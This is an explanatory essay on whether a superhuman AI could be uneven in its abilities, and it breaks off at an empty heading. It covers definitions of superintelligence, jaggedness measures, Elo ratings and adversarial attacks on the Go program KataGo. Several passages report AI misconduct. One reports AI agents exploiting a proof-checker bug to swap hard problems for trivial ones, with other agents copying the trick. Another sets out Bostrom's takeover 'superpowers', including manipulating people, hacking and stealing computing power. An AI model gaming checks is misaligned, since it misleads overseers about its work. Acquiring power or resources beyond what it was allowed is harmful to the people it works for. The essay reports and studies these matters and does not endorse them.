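# Whether an AI superhuman in every domain could still be uneven in its abilities

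## Two kinds of unevenness: below and above the human level

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are better at some tasks than at others, in a pattern that differs from the human one. Researchers call this jaggedness. Most writing about it concerns systems that match experts at hard tasks but fail at things most people find easy. A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest, where a domain is a class of tasks on which people judge performance together, such as chess, persuasion or software engineering. Such a system would have few of these failures, perhaps none, but it could still be far better at some things than at others. Whether it would be, and whether that would matter to anyone, are separate questions from whether today's systems fail at easy tasks.

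### One example, drawn twice

A capability profile lists a system's performance in each domain. The two profiles below are invented for illustration. A score of 1 means the system matches the best human in that domain, and a score of 2 means it is twice as good. This scale assumes that "twice as good" has a meaning in every domain, which is a strong assumption for something like persuasion but is adequate for an illustration.

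| Domain | Earlier system | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 20 | 1,000 |
| Mathematics | 3 | 200 |
| Software engineering | 2 | 30 |
| Persuasion | 0.8 | 3 |
| Designing experiments | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The earlier system has two gaps below human level, in persuasion and in designing experiments. The later system exceeds the human baseline in every row, but its margin, the amount by which it does so, varies widely. It designs experiments only a tenth better than the best human and plays chess a thousand times as well, so it is uneven above human level. Designing experiments is its lagging ability, meaning the one with the smallest margin in a profile that is superhuman throughout.

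Between the two systems, the lowest score rose from 0.5 to 1.1, and the ratio of the highest score to the lowest rose from 40 to about 900. The ratio did not have to grow. If every score of the earlier system were multiplied by 2.2, the lowest would also be 1.1, but the ratio would still be 40. A system that scored between 1.1 and 1.5 in everything would have a ratio below 1.4. The later system and these two hypothetical ones all exceed the human level by the same amount at their weakest point. The lowest score sets no upper limit on the others, so the spread can't be inferred from it.

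*On Jaggedness* (2026), a short essay, points out that if the spread in a system's abilities is already large, its average and best performance will be far beyond human level by the time its worst performance reaches that level. The essay also claims that the spread is growing in present systems, because their best performance keeps improving while their worst remains well below human level. This claim concerns systems that are still worse than people at some tasks, and it does not establish what happens to the spread once they no longer are.

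Jaggedness is usually defined relative to the human pattern of abilities. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), treats a model as smooth if its peaks and valleys resemble those of the human population. Its proposed jaggedness index is zero for a system that beats people by the same amount at everything, so a system that is superhuman throughout can still be jagged if its lead over people varies. But the dangers the paper describes mostly involve a real deficit, such as great skill at coding combined with too little awareness of context to use it safely. It isn't obvious that those worries carry over to a system whose awareness of context is superhuman, but less so than its coding.

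### What counts as superintelligence

The oldest of the standard definitions is the strictest about breadth. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine must beat humans by a wide margin in every intellectual activity, but Good did not specify how wide, or whether the margins should be similar across activities. He went on to argue that since designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design still better ones. This argument depends only on the machine's ability to design machines, so its margins in other activities could be any size.

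Later definitions did not require superiority in "all" fields. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) describes an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people "in practically every field", and it counts social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", the version that most people now quote.

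Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires an AI to exceed people in "virtually" all domains, so it allows some exceptions. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) illustrates this definition with a superintelligence that fails to exceed people in three of 20 domains. Such a system has both kinds of unevenness. To study unevenness above human level by itself, we have to assume an AI that exceeds people in "all" domains, as in Good's definition, which is a stronger condition than Bostrom's.

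Sotos contrasted his superintelligence with what he called a savant, a computing system that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains. Pocket calculators and programs that predict how proteins fold are both savants. A savant's gaps are below human level, so a person working with it can easily fill them all. Sotos also described this pairing, which does at least as well as a human in every domain and better in the savant's own. A person cannot fill the gaps of the later system in the table this way, because the person is not better than it in any row.

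Sotos drew the contrast to argue that savants are the nearer danger. He reasoned that a superintelligence must excel at everything, including biotechnology, so superb biotechnology software has to exist before a superintelligence does. This holds if abilities arrive one at a time. But a single system that improved in every domain at once could pass the human level in biotechnology and most other domains together, without going through a savant stage first.

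### Yudkowsky's scale

In the wiki entry *Superintelligent*, last edited in 2016, Yudkowsky grades performance within a single domain. A subhuman or infrahuman system does worse than most people, and a par-human one does about as well as most. A weakly superhuman system beats everyone most of the time and most people all of the time. A strongly superhuman one beats everyone by a significant margin. Optimal performance, the highest grade, cannot be improved on. He defines a superintelligence as strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in every cognitive domain.

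The later system in the table probably fails this standard. It has no gaps, but its score of 1.1 in designing experiments looks like weak superhumanity, and Yudkowsky requires more. His definition therefore sets a firmer lower limit on the margins than Good's does, but it sets no upper limit. Scores of 3 and 1,000 both count as strongly superhuman, and almost all unevenness above human level falls within that one category.

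Optimality is included as an alternative because of games like tic-tac-toe. A careful adult never loses at it, so even a machine that lacks no ability can only draw against such a player, and its margin is zero. Yudkowsky added that a superintelligence that badly wanted to win a real-world game might sabotage its opponent, using the much wider range of options outside the grid. Tic-tac-toe therefore has a ceiling that people already reach only if the domain is limited to play within the rules, rather than winning by any available means.

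Ismail (2022) handled draws more generously in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, calling a general system superhuman if it outperforms people in at least one game, is never outperformed in any, and never plays in a way that experts would judge below average. That definition allows for draws at tic-tac-toe, but it also admits a system that beats people at chess and only ties with them at every other game. Checkers is an intermediate case because perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, but people make mistakes that a perfect program can exploit. The sensible reading of "superhuman in every domain" is that the system outperforms people wherever that is possible and ties with them only where they already play perfectly.

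Yudkowsky also used a different test, which compares the AI working alone with the AI plus human advice. A system is efficient relative to humans in a domain when the advice does not improve its performance. For beliefs, this means that no person or group can predict which way the system's estimates will be wrong. Its estimate of the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun may be wrong, for example, but nobody could predict that it is 10 percent too low because hydrogen atoms are light, since the system will already have allowed for that. Yudkowsky compared this to the stock market, where an investor without private information cannot predict a 20 percent rise in Microsoft's share price six months ahead. For choices, efficiency means that no human can think of a plan that would serve the system's goals better than the one it adopts.

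An AI can be superhuman without being efficient. A chess program might win every game against grandmasters but occasionally play a move that a grandmaster can see is wrong. It would be strongly superhuman but not efficient. Overall scores like those in the table cannot reveal such mistakes. Whether people have something to offer a system that outperforms them in every domain depends on whether it still makes them. Yudkowsky thought that a superintelligence should almost always be efficient relative to every human and every human group.

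### Which humans

All of these definitions compare a machine with people, so whether it counts as superhuman depends on which people are chosen. Good compared it with any individual, and Bostrom with the best brains. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarises the "Levels of AGI" scheme that Morris and co-authors proposed in 2024. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system of about human ability across a wide range of tasks. The scheme's highest level is for systems that outperform 100 percent of humans. Its examples of narrow systems at that level are the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold and the game-playing programs AlphaZero and Stockfish.

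Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets the highest bar. It places AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) above large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. For example, an ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The paper fixes the technology at 2010 because better tools make people more capable, so a human baseline that includes current technology keeps rising. In the extreme case, the humans could match any ASI by building one and giving it the task. AlphaFold and AlphaGo, the program that beat a top professional at Go, do not qualify as ASI however high their scores, because each is superhuman in only one domain.

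Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, under which a system is an ASI once it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of people. This is close to Yudkowsky's efficiency, applied to general intelligence as a whole. They rejected it because it might set the bar much higher, especially if people can amplify their abilities with AI, and because it could wrongly suggest that people are obsolete, when somebody still has to direct the system towards results that humans find worthwhile.

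Changing the human baseline changes the shape of a system's profile as well as which systems qualify, so a claim that a system is uneven above the human level must specify which humans it is compared with. The later system in the table is 30 times as good as the best software engineer, but a company with tens of thousands of engineers and ten years might well outdo it, and the system's software score would then drop below 1. Its chess score would drop much less, because a large group of grandmasters conferring over one board probably doesn't play enormously better than the strongest of them. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the third chapter of Bostrom's book, explains that a collective is especially good at work that its members can divide into parts and do in parallel. Margins therefore shrink most in those domains when the baseline is a large organization. When the baseline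 is the median adult, margins grow in any domain that takes long training, such as programming, which most adults cannot do at all.

A system that performed at expert level in every field and above it in none would have a margin of zero against each field's specialists. Genewein and colleagues say that it would still arguably be a form of superintelligence. This seems reasonable, since no person is an expert in everything.

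*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further, arguing that "human-level" has no fixed meaning because people differ in ability, education, culture and access to tools, and because there is no agreed list of tasks or way of adding up the results. The differences between people matter much less when the bar is very high, since a system that beats the best organized experts in a domain also beats everyone less capable. The lack of an agreed task list is a harder problem, because the same system can look more or less uneven depending on whether "mathematics" is split into ten domains or merged with software engineering.

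### A conditional question

Nobody has shown that any present system is superhuman in every domain. Genewein and colleagues, who cite hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts among recent achievements, still describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (March 2026) lists several abilities in which models fell short of people, including common sense, updating knowledge, and metacognition (monitoring one's own performance in order to correct it). The paper acknowledges that new releases may fix its particular examples, and some may already be fixed. Unevenness above the human level is therefore a hypothetical question about how much a system's margins over people would vary if it had no gaps left.

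The usual vocabulary makes the question easy to miss because it places each AI system at a single level. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes the usual ranking, with narrow AI at the bottom, AGI at roughly the human level and superintelligence above it, and criticises the assumption that intelligence has a single linear order. Bostrom's own account is less simple. According to the reading-group guide, he distinguished superintelligences that think faster, that combine many minds, or that think better. He held that each kind is directly suited to different tasks, though each could eventually produce the others and so do the same tasks indirectly.

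That leaves room for three positions. The first is that the unevenness disappears because a sufficiently capable system would repair its own relative weaknesses. Morris and colleagues concede that this could happen, but they expect the unevenness to last. The second is that it lasts but stops mattering to people, because even the system's weakest ability would exceed theirs. The third is that it lasts and still matters, because a lagging ability can hold back work that depends on it, and because AI systems with different strengths may be better or worse at checking one another.

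## Measuring differences between abilities that all exceed the human level

All three positions concern how much a system's margins over people differ, so testing them requires a way to compare those margins. In the comments on *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, an online post against charts that rank people and AI along one line, a commenter asked how long it would be before AI was "out of sight of expert humans" at one thing and "merely far above them" at another. The poster replied that even if AI came to surpass people broadly, a single line would be a poor way to describe it. "Out of sight" suggests a larger margin than "far above", but showing that it is larger requires measuring both on the same scale. Most of the existing scales work badly above the human level.

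### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues give the most explicit recipe. For each task, take the system's score x, subtract the average score μ of a human population, and divide by that population's standard deviation σ, which measures how widely people's scores vary:

z = (x − μ) / σ

This z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the system beats the average person, or falls short if the number is negative. Then clip the extreme values, so that any z-score above a chosen limit C becomes C and any below −C becomes −C. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores z′ over all N tasks, where m is their mean:

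J = √( Σ(z′ − m)² / N )

J can therefore never exceed C.

The paper works through an example with two Google models and two tests. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 15 questions, the human comparison group averaged 6.24 correct answers with a standard deviation of 3.5. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2 percent with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on AIME and 41 percent on ARC-AGI-1, which gives z-scores of 1.99 and −1.02 and a J of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25 and 75 percent, which gives z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47 and a J of 0.91.

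With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores. Two tasks are far too few to show that Gemini models are becoming more even in general, and Morris and colleagues offered the numbers only to illustrate the method. Gemini 3 Pro scores above the human average on both tasks, so its J of 0.91 measures unevenness without any deficit relative to the average human, though not necessarily relative to the best human.

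Suppose a system exceeds the human average by 4, 5, 6 and 20 standard deviations in four domains. Clipping the margins at C = 3 makes them all equal, so the jaggedness measure J is 0, the value for a perfectly smooth system. With C = 10, only the margin of 20 is clipped, and J is about 2.3. Without clipping, J is about 6.5. The same system can therefore score as perfectly smooth or very jagged, depending on C.

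The same problem would arise with almost any system that is superhuman in every domain. If people's scores follow a normal distribution, about one person in 740 scores more than 3 standard deviations above the average. A system that beats the best person in a large population in every domain would score well above that level in each one. All its z-scores would then be capped at 3, and its index would be 0 however uneven its abilities were.

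Morris and colleagues had good reasons to clip the z-scores. In the example, the margin of 20 accounts for about three quarters of the unclipped variance, so without a limit J would mostly reflect that one domain. Where no human can do a task, everyone gets the same score, σ is zero, and the z-score is infinite. They conceded that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggested tying it to the 99th or 99.9th percentile of human performance, which correspond to z-scores of 2.3 and 3.1. Those limits are sensible for comparing systems that still have real deficits, but they remove the differences between abilities that all far exceed the human level.

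The paper also mentions methods based on the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their median. For the four margins above, it is 1. That is better than 0, but it would be 1 whether the largest margin were 7 or 7,000.

Clipping can also create a false trend. If a series of models improves in every domain, but at very different rates, J falls to 0 once the last domain passes the limit, and it stays there. A plot of J over time would show the unevenness disappearing even if it remained.

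Percentiles also cannot show differences between abilities that all exceed those of everyone tested. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose profiles that show what percentage of a human sample a system outperforms in each of ten cognitive faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. A system that outperforms everyone in all ten would score 100 percent on each, so its profile would be flat. They considered comparing systems with the best score in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. One exceptional person can raise it considerably, and a larger sample will usually contain someone better.

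### Ratings, time and team size

Competitive games use a scale with no fixed top. In the Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo designed for chess, a player's expected score per game counts a win as 1 and a draw as a half. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

In the Elo rating system, a lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91, or ten wins for every loss if there are no draws. Each further 400 points multiplies those odds by ten, so in principle two very large margins still get different numbers.

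The largest gaps are the hardest to measure. A player who wins every game has a score of 1, and no finite rating gap corresponds to that score. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, treats the gap in such cases as indeterminate and writes it notionally as 800 points. FIDE also used to clip gaps when it updated ratings, treating any gap above 400 points as exactly 400. A grandmaster therefore gained at least 0.8 rating points for every win over a much weaker opponent, according to ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*. FIDE later dropped the limit for its highest-rated players.

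Nobody can directly measure how far the best Go programs exceed people, because people lose nearly every game. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated the lead through a chain of comparisons. They started with ELF OpenGo, a program that had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, and assumed that it would beat the strongest human at least 90 percent of the time, a lead of about 400 rating points. They then added the rating differences between programs that had played one another. This put KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, more than 600 points above the top human. The initial 400-point estimate is uncertain, because they calculated that 20 straight wins are compatible with a true win rate as low as 83 percent, which would mean a lead of about 280 points.

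The size of KataGo's lead, and even whether it has one, also depends on how much it searches before each move. Wang and colleagues put it at about 2,740 points, the level of a weak professional, when it does no search and plays the first move its neural network suggests. With 8 search steps per move it reaches about 3,060, which is within the world's top 500, and with 512 steps about 4,500.

Time and money have the same units in every domain, so an AI's margin over people could be measured by how long they would need to match its result, or how much they would have to spend. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring response speed separately from ability, because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections. For example, a system that proofreads as accurately as the best human but a thousand times faster has a large margin in speed and none in accuracy. Time also can't measure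 the margin if people could never match the result, however long they worked.

Another measure is the number of people needed to equal the AI. Genewein and colleagues define their human collective as the best that a large group could achieve, through either its best individual or a team of the ideal size, so adding members never lowers the human result. Large groups gain most on work they can divide up. A thousand proofreaders could therefore match the fast system, but a thousand grandmasters might still lose to a chess program rated a few hundred points above the best of them.

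The chess program has the larger margin when measured by the number of people needed to match it, and that margin may be infinite. The proofreading system is further ahead on time spent on the work, because the chess program can use as much of its clock as a human does. Neither scale can be converted into the other, so an ability that lags on one may lead on the other. A claim that an AI is much further ahead in chess than in proofreading therefore means little without a stated scale.

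### Low ceilings and luck

Even scores on a single test can be compared on more than one scale. Suppose the best human scores 98 out of 100 on one test and 30 on another, and an AI scores 99.9 and 60. The AI leads by 1.9 points on the first test and 30 on the second, so its lead in points is smaller on the first. But the best human makes 20 times as many errors as the AI on the first test and only 1.75 times as many on the second, so measured by errors, the AI's lead is smaller on the second.

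The AI could not have beaten the best human by more than 2 points on the first test, because the best human was only 2 points short of a perfect score. The AI is almost perfect on that test, while on the second it leads people by much more but is 40 points short of perfect. A system's lead over people is therefore separate from its distance to the best possible performance, and an ability with a small lead may have no room left to improve.

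The two tests that Morris and colleagues used have this problem. A system that answered every question correctly would have a z-score of 2.50 on AIME 2025 and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1. Both scores are below the limit of 3, so neither is clipped, and J would be 0.47. This unevenness comes entirely from the tests, because a perfect score is more standard deviations above the human average on AIME 2025 than on ARC-AGI-1. The system could lower J only by answering some mathematics questions incorrectly.

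Luck narrows margins in a similar way. If a coin toss decided half of all matches in a game and the better player always won the other half, a perfect player would win 75 percent of the time and could never be more than about 190 Elo points ahead of anyone. In Go, which involves no luck, a program can apparently lead the best human by 600 points. This difference comes from the games and would remain even if the programs for both games played perfectly. Predicting elections or share prices is probably closer to the coin-toss game than to Go, so even a perfect forecaster might appear only slightly superhuman.

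Knowing the best possible performance in each domain would help measure these differences, but people rarely know it. It is easy to write a program that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly. Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions, and nobody can compute perfect play. However, KataGo steadily improves with more search, which shows that it was not playing perfectly with less. Nobody has even this much evidence about how close a system is to the best possible persuasion or experimental design. Genewein and colleagues discuss a theoretical upper limit on intelligence in general, but no computer could calculate it exactly.

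### Where one domain ends and another begins

A domain score is an average over the tasks that someone has chosen to include in the domain. Suppose two domains each contain two kinds of task, and the system's margins over human level are 1 and 9 in one domain and 4 and 6 in the other. Both domains average 5, so a profile that lists only the domains is even, while one that lists all four kinds of task has a standard deviation of about 2.9. If the margins in one domain were −1 and 11, its average would still be 5, and the two-domain profile would not show that the system was below human level on one kind of task.

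Users of current language models encounter gaps like this. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "pockets" of high competence and "holes" of high error within a single task space, where a model can answer one question well and fail on another that looks almost the same. These models are not superhuman in every domain, however. The best evidence that a system can be far better than people on average and still have such holes comes from Go.

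Wang and colleagues trained programs, which they call adversaries, solely to beat KataGo. The adversaries played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from their own moves. They could run KataGo's neural network on any position but had no access to its weights.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13 percent as much computing as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the protected version. The rule created a new weakness by forcing KataGo to move in some positions where it should have passed.

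Another adversary, trained against the protected version, found a deeper flaw. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, which KataGo failed to defend, and then captured the ring. This adversary won every game when KataGo played without search and 97 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 search steps per move, far more than it needs to be superhuman. At 10 million steps, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent until shortly before it lost the ring, often until one move before.

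The adversary was a poor Go player that amateurs could beat. But one of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied its games and, using its strategy, won more than 90 percent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

These results don't fit on an Elo scale. An adversary that wins 97 percent of its games against KataGo should be about 600 points above it, and KataGo is about 600 points above the best human. Yet amateurs beat the adversary. Elo assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. The estimate of KataGo's lead over people depends on the same assumption, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so it describes KataGo's strength against opponents who play ordinary Go.

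KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games, 0.08 percent at first, from positions with rings. The existing adversary soon stopped winning, but it regained much of its success after further training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness. The first two rows of the table give results from Wang and colleagues, and the others give those of Tseng and colleagues.

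| Defending program | Attack | Defender's search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
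| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | New attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | New attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating earlier positions. The other attacks all use some form of ring. People barely notice the differences between these rings and find them all about equally easy to handle, but KataGo had to learn each one almost from scratch. After nine rounds of training, KataGo beat nearly every attacker it had trained against, but a new attacker that used less than 5 percent of KataGo's training computation could beat it at 512 search steps.

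The defences did make attacks harder, as the new attacker's 4 percent win rate at 4,096 steps shows. Tseng and colleagues also found that protecting KataGo against any one known attack takes few resources compared with finding the attack, and they think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually close the gap. They suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program learns mainly by playing against itself, so its opponent has the same blind spots and never exploits them.

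### Superhuman on average or in the worst case

KataGo is far better than humans at Go on average, but worse than an amateur at defending a ring of stones. Scoring Go as a single domain hides this weakness, while scoring ring positions separately reveals it. The meaning of "superhuman in every domain" therefore depends on how finely abilities are divided into domains.

Dividing domains further does not settle the matter, because there is no natural place to stop. If every question or board position were its own domain, almost no system could be superhuman in all of them, because with billions of people, nearly any question the machine gets wrong will be one that somebody happens to get right. Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo was bound to have weak spots, since no person or program can play a game as complex as Go perfectly.

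A strict worst-case test is also hard to apply fairly. Human experts have weak spots too, but no attacker can find them by playing a million games against a fixed copy of a grandmaster. A grandmaster who lost to a strange trick would also learn from it before the next game, which the copy of KataGo under attack could not do.

Tseng and colleagues offer a more useful test, calling a program "human robust" if no opponent can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would not. This is close to Yudkowsky's idea of efficiency, which means that human advice would not improve the system's performance. KataGo fails both tests, since an amateur could have told it to protect the ring. Tseng and colleagues also measure robustness by how much computing an attacker needs for training, and by whether the defender can overcome a weakness by thinking longer. Those measures are useful for security,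 but neither involves a comparison with people.

The most sensible reading of "superhuman in every domain" is that the system beats people on average in each domain, and that no domain contains a recognisable class of situations in which people reliably do better. This allows occasional mistakes but rules out a systematic weakness, such as a Go program's failure to judge ring-shaped groups of stones correctly. Unevenness above human level is then the remaining variation in the margins by which the system beats people, measured on a scale that the evaluator chooses and states.

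It is uncertain how often other systems would fail this test. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and if self-play is the cause, systems trained in other ways may not share the flaw. Tseng and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that Go should be one of the easier places to make a system robust, because it has fixed rules and few legal moves, its programs learn by competing, and their average lead over people is enormous.

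It would also be hard to know that a system had passed. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it to practise and analyse their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the ring before the adversary did.

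## The case that a superhuman AI would even out

There are four arguments that a superhuman AI's abilities would even out. The AI might repair its weaker abilities, use one strength to acquire others, rely on a single capacity for everything it does, or approach a theoretical limit on intelligence. Writers mostly developed these arguments to show how far or how fast AI could surpass people, so they may not establish that its lead would become similar across domains.

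### Self-repair

The argument starts from Good's observation that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. An AI that does AI research better than any person could test itself in every domain, find the ability that lags, work out whether the data, the training method or the design is at fault, and train a successor without the weakness. The successor would also be a better researcher and could repeat the process. AlphaZero is a limited precedent. Genewein and colleagues describe how it reached superhuman play with a fixed design by learning from data from its own earlier play.

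Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, explained why a superhuman AI might not tolerate obstacles to its growth. In 1942, physicists in Chicago controlled the first artificial nuclear chain reaction by pushing cadmium-covered rods, which absorb neutrons, into a heap of uranium bricks. The bricks don't push the rods back out, but a rational agent tries to remove or bypass whatever slows it down. A lagging ability that held back the rest of an AI's work would be an obvious thing to fix.

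Morris and colleagues concede that a sufficiently advanced AGI, or perhaps a superintelligence, might "bootstrap its own learning so as to eliminate any relative skill deficits". Today's uneven profiles would then be a passing stage. The concession is broad, because a "relative" deficit could include an ability that far exceeds the human level but trails the system's other abilities. However, Morris and colleagues don't describe how the bootstrapping would work, and a system that could remove its deficits might not do so.

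Training a lagging ability makes a system's abilities more even only if the lagging one grows faster than the leading ones. The invented system from the start of this discussion scored 1.1 in designing experiments and 1,000 in chess, where 1 is the best human. If both scores double every year, the ratio between them stays at about 900. If experimental design doubles every year and chess grows by only 50 percent, the ratio shrinks by a quarter each year and takes 22 years to fall below 2. The difference between the scores grows throughout those 22 years, so the system would seem less even to anyone who measured the gap by subtraction.

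The best reason to expect lagging abilities to grow faster is diminishing returns. Yudkowsky described the view that each equal step in performance takes exponentially more work, because the easy improvements are made first and most search spaces are exponentially large. Chess seems to fit this view. As computing power grows exponentially, the number of moves a given program can look ahead grows linearly, and its Elo rating appears to grow linearly too. On this view, a lagging ability can catch up with relatively little work. If each step requires doubling the work done so far, an ability that has received 1,000 units of work needs another 1,000 for its next step, while one that has received 10 needs only 10 more.

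This argument works if both abilities are on the same curve. But an ability may lag because its own curve is flatter, in which case plenty of work has already gone into it and the next improvement would take a lot more. The argument is also in some tension with the idea of explosive self-improvement. Yudkowsky presented diminishing returns as a reason self-improvement might fizzle out. He quoted the philosopher David Chalmers's "proportionality thesis", on which an increase in a system's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If that held for each ability separately, the unevenness of each generation would carry over to the next.

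Self-repair also requires a way to tell whether a change has helped. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reviews research on human expertise and finds that practice builds skill only where there is good feedback. It reproduces the psychologist James Shanteau's list, in which weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants perform well, while intelligence analysts, parole officers and stockbrokers perform badly. Weather forecasters do the same kind of task every day and soon learn whether they were right, but intelligence analysts face a new situation each time and may never find out. An AI whose lagging ability resembled the analyst's would have trouble telling which of two versions of itself was better, however good it was at AI research in general.

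Automated feedback can also go wrong. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment where AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organizers but could not stop the cheating. A self-improving system that relied on such a checker could treat its weakness in mathematics as fixed when it had only found a bug. Morris and colleagues suggest that training on tasks with checkable answers may make models more jagged, because it pushes them towards specific goals, and that more varied initial training data may make them smoother. They propose measuring both possibilities.

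People have sometimes created feedback where there was little. In the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest, volunteers estimated the probability of political events and were scored for accuracy. The best of them, known as superforecasters, outperformed professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data, although most had no special knowledge of the subjects. Their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than other participants' forecasts 100 days ahead. An AI could organize far more of this practice, but it could not quickly check forecasts about the next decade. Genewein and colleagues point out that chemical reactions, organisms and societies change at their own pace. Self-improvement would probably go faster in programming, where a test takes seconds, than in designing biological experiments, so it could make an AI's abilities less even, at least for a while.

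Even if a weakness can be repaired, whoever directs the research, whether a company or the AI itself, must find the repair worth the effort. Yudkowsky's rational agent puts its effort where it expects the most benefit, which is not always its weakest ability, especially when training effort is limited. A weakness that blocks other work would be worth fixing. But if a company's system were already ten times as persuasive as any human and a thousand times as good at chess, the company would need some reason other than evening out the two abilities to make it a thousand times as persuasive.

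### Turning one strength into others

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed six "superpowers" that would matter for an AI trying to take control of the world:

- intelligence amplification, or improving its own intelligence
- strategizing, or achieving distant goals against opposition
- social manipulation
- hacking
- technology research
- economic productivity

He defined them relative to the rest of civilization, so an AI has the hacking superpower if it is far better at hacking than everyone else and their tools combined. *Superintelligence 8*, the reading-group guide to that chapter, notes that AI systems might have very different skill profiles, but that some narrow skills could produce many others. For example, an AI that was good at AI research but had poor social skills might build the social skills it lacked.

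A system could also use strengths other than AI research to fix its weaknesses, though less directly. A system that excelled at social manipulation could persuade human researchers to improve it. One that excelled at making money could hire them, and one that excelled at hacking could steal computing power. This argument assumes less than the one from self-repair, because the system only needs one strength large enough to obtain good AI research and doesn't have to begin as a superb AI researcher itself.

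The argument gives a good reason to expect that gaps below human level would not last in such a system. It gives much less reason to expect the system to exceed humans by the same margin in every domain. A system has all six superpowers once it greatly exceeds civilization in each, and it could do so by a factor of 5 in one and 5,000 in another. An AI that uses its other abilities to gain social skill needs only enough to overcome the obstacle it faces, and nothing in the argument requires it to continue until its social skill matches its hacking.

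Conversion also takes time, and it may take more resources for some pairs of abilities than for others. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay objecting to Bostrom's treatment of intelligence as a single dimension, suggests that abilities may help, not affect or even hinder one another. If training for one ability damaged another, a system might have to choose which to improve, or keep the two in separate models.

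Keeping them separate makes it unclear what counts as the system's own ability. Suppose an AI is mediocre at chess but can write and run a superb chess program. Morris and colleagues distinguish between measuring a model alone and measuring the whole system, including its tools. This AI would lag at chess if measured alone, but not if measured with its tools. In Bostrom's terms, which *Superintelligence 5* adopts, the chess program is within the AI's "indirect reach" because the AI can create something that does the task. Convertibility is most plausible as a claim about indirect reach. Two systems that could eventually build the same things may still differ greatly in what they do well at a given time and in how long they would take to build the rest.

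### A single underlying capacity

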